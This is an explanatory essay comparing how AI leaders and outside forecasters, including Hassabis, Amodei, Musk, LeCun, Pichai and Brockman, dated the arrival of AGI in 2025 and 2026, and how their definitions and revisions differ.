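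Amodei thus expected something more impressive than ordinary human ability, and expected it sooner. His definition requires excellence in "most" fields, while Hassabis's requires every human cognitive ability, so a very uneven system could meet Amodei's first. The definitions therefore don't necessarily make the disagreement about speed larger than the dates suggest, as they would if powerful AI were simply a harder version of AGI. Still, laureate-level work across most of science is so demanding that Amodei must also have expected faster progress.

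Amodei and Hassabis discussed AGI at Davos in January 2026, in a session that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast. Amodei based his short timeline on a feedback loop in which AI models write code and do AI research, producing better models that do the research faster. Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics would go quickly, because a computer can check the results. He expected the natural sciences to take longer, because somebody has to run the experiments and because thinking of a good question is harder than answering one. They disagreed about how much of the work the loop can cover, so agreeing on a definition of AGI would not settle the matter.

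Musk's forecast is the hardest to explain by differences in definition, because he set a higher bar than Hassabis or Amodei: AI smarter than any human at anything. At an event for young founders run by the start-up investor Y Combinator in June 2025, he said that such "digital superintelligence" might arrive that year, and if not, then certainly the next. Six months earlier, he had posted on X that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he pushed his date back by about a year, saying it might happen by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

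LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, expected progress to be slower than Pichai did. In an October 2024 post on X, he put human-level AI several years to a decade away and warned that it could take much longer, because things in AI almost always do. He argues that language models trained mostly on text can't learn to understand the physical world, and that AI needs "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds them. The mathematical results of 2026 are weak evidence against this view, since proving a theorem doesn't require understanding how objects move.

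### Hassabis moves his date closer

Hassabis gave at least four forecasts in 2026. He usually states them as a number of years away, so they are hard to compare without converting them to dates.

| When he spoke | What he said | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Just after 2030 | 2031 |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 |
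| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, before the margin |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In April, Stebbings asked Hassabis whether AGI now seemed closer than he had thought, and Hassabis replied, "Not really." In late May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* attributes the change to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and said coding agents were already making engineers much more productive. He called this "soft self-improvement" because the systems were not yet getting better on their own.

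Hassabis gave the June forecast at Stanford's business school, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). He gave the October forecast in a Wall Street Journal interview. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that links to the interview, names the journalist as Ben Cohen. "It's soon," Hassabis told him. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

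The passing of time explains only a small part of the fall from "three to five" years to "two to three". The middle of the range moved from mid-2030 in June to spring 2029 in October, so Hassabis had brought the date forward by about 14 months in four months. Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, with some citing longer windows from Davos and an AI summit in India that February. The exact changes in his forecast are therefore uncertain, but his timeline shortens in every version.

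Hassabis says that his definition of AGI hasn't changed, which suggests that he has revised his view of how fast AI is progressing. InternetUA reports that he still stresses the word "general" and expects AGI to differ from current models by reasoning consistently and having original ideas. His reasons in October are less clear. 澎湃新闻 suggests that one was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, and mentions its $2.1 billion funding round and its plan to begin human trials. The funding round is poor evidence about when AI will match the whole human mind, because it reflects investors' enthusiasm for a drug company.

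Hassabis has also proposed a test that goes well beyond his definition of AGI. In what he calls the Einstein Test, researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost every human would fail this test, and so could a system that can do everything an ordinary person can. A forecast based on his definition could therefore come true years before one based on the test.

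### OpenAI's president says AGI is here

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

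This was Brockman's own opinion. Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Brockman also made the claim hard to test by calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

The term "AGI" used to have legal consequences for OpenAI, because an earlier agreement with Microsoft tied certain rights to the arrival of AGI. Brockman told reporters that this arrival no longer triggered anything in the contract. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use without legal consequences. That is a little too cynical, since Brockman may well believe what he said, but it explains why a company president could say it so casually.

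OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more precisely, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's failures in Epoch AI's office tests are evidence that it doesn't meet that definition, though the tests cover only one employer's work. Brockman's claim and Pichai's forecast can both be right if the two men meant different things by AGI, and neither defined it precisely enough to rule this out.

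### What Pichai said in 2026

Pichai talked about AGI in two podcast interviews after Google I/O in May 2026. The first was with Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, the day after the conference's main announcements. A host asked whether he was "AGI pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Pichai said the technology was making foundational progress towards it. He was "less able to predict with certainty" whether it would take three to five years or five to ten, but recent progress made him feel it was "on the closer side than not".

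Counting from May 2026, the first range runs from 2029 to 2031 and the second from 2031 to 2036. His 2025 answer, slightly after 2030, falls about where they meet, so leaning towards the closer range means his date is either unchanged or slightly earlier, a much smaller change than Hassabis made. The wording of Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026) comes from a CEOInterviews.AI transcript that gets his name wrong ("Senor Pachai"), so the exact phrases may be off, but he discusses both ranges at enough length that his meaning is clear.

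He also explained why he keeps saying the label doesn't matter. Even if AGI were ten years away, he said, the technology would be far more powerful in three, and he didn't want people to think they could put off preparing. This is a better argument than the one he gave Fridman, which was mostly a complaint about shifting definitions, but it is also a reason to play down any date, even a correct one.

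One of the hosts then asked about Hassabis's keynote remark that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Pichai said that Hassabis was using "singularity" to mean the advent of AGI, which Hassabis had put at "2030 or so". Pichai did not quite adopt that forecast, adding, "If you believe that, it makes sense."

The second interview was with Nilay Patel of The Verge, for the Decoder podcast. Patel asked whether AGI was three or five years off. Pichai named no date and said he had always answered that the timeline doesn't matter, although in 2025 he had given Fridman a date.

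PPC Land (2026) got this exchange partly wrong. It correctly reports that Pichai declined to name a year, but it also says he "placed the window in the range of three to five years", when it was Patel who gave those numbers in the closing exchange. The article does call them "a rough industry conversation point", but a reader who skims it will think Pichai made a new forecast. The range happens to be close to the one Pichai had leaned towards on Hard Fork a few days earlier, so that interview is the better source to cite for his view.

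On Decoder, Pichai gave his own definition of AGI, which he had not done on the 2025 podcast. According to PPC Land, he said that he and Hassabis both take AGI to mean a system that roughly matches people across the full breadth of their mental work, and that Google was working on a formal public statement of its definition. This definition requires more breadth than Fridman's, but we can't infer from it which definition Pichai had in mind a year earlier.

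Pichai's later public remarks were more about business than timelines. On Alphabet's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, he said the company had "gotten more bullish on the opportunities ahead" over the past year, according to the profile of him that accompanies the Hard Fork transcript. The remark gives no date for AGI, though investors might take it as a sign of faster progress.

### A discovery five months later

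Pichai also told Patel, in PPC Land's paraphrase, that machines had not yet made genuinely novel discoveries without human prompting. That claim was much harder to defend within five months.

The 3-SAT problem starts with a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false. The task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2^n attempts for n variables, which is about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running times all still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that this growth was unavoidable, and that any method would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero.

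Anthropic's October 2026 paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger, so no fixed positive c can satisfy the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

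This was a novel discovery by any ordinary standard, and a surprising one, since many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. Whether it happened "without human prompting" depends on what Pichai meant. People didn't supply the key idea, but they had posed the question decades earlier, so Hassabis's point at Davos that good questions are harder than good answers still applies. Pichai was describing the AI of May 2026, so an October result doesn't make him wrong. But it removes, or at least greatly weakens, one of his reasons for thinking AGI was still some way off.

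### Two outside forecasts

Forecasters outside the large AI companies disagree with one another far more than the companies' leaders do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will reach a broader milestone, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028.

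The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, and without that assumption they would be the same or later.

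The definitions explain little of this gap of around twenty years. Beating the top experts is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but "every" occupation is stricter than "virtually all" tasks, and a single profession where AI lagged could delay the institute's milestone for years. For the definitions to explain the gap, though, most of the panel's members would have to believe that such exceptions will last for decades after AI has overtaken the best people almost everywhere else, which seems strange. More likely, they expect much slower progress.

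The panelists also answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The AI Futures Project made its forecast after both, and its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is the feedback loop Amodei described. If the estimate is right and the effect keeps growing, the panel's dates are much too late. If the speed-up stays confined to coding and other work that a computer can check, the AI Futures Project's dates are too early, and reaching AGI in the early 2030s, as Pichai forecast, would be quite fast.
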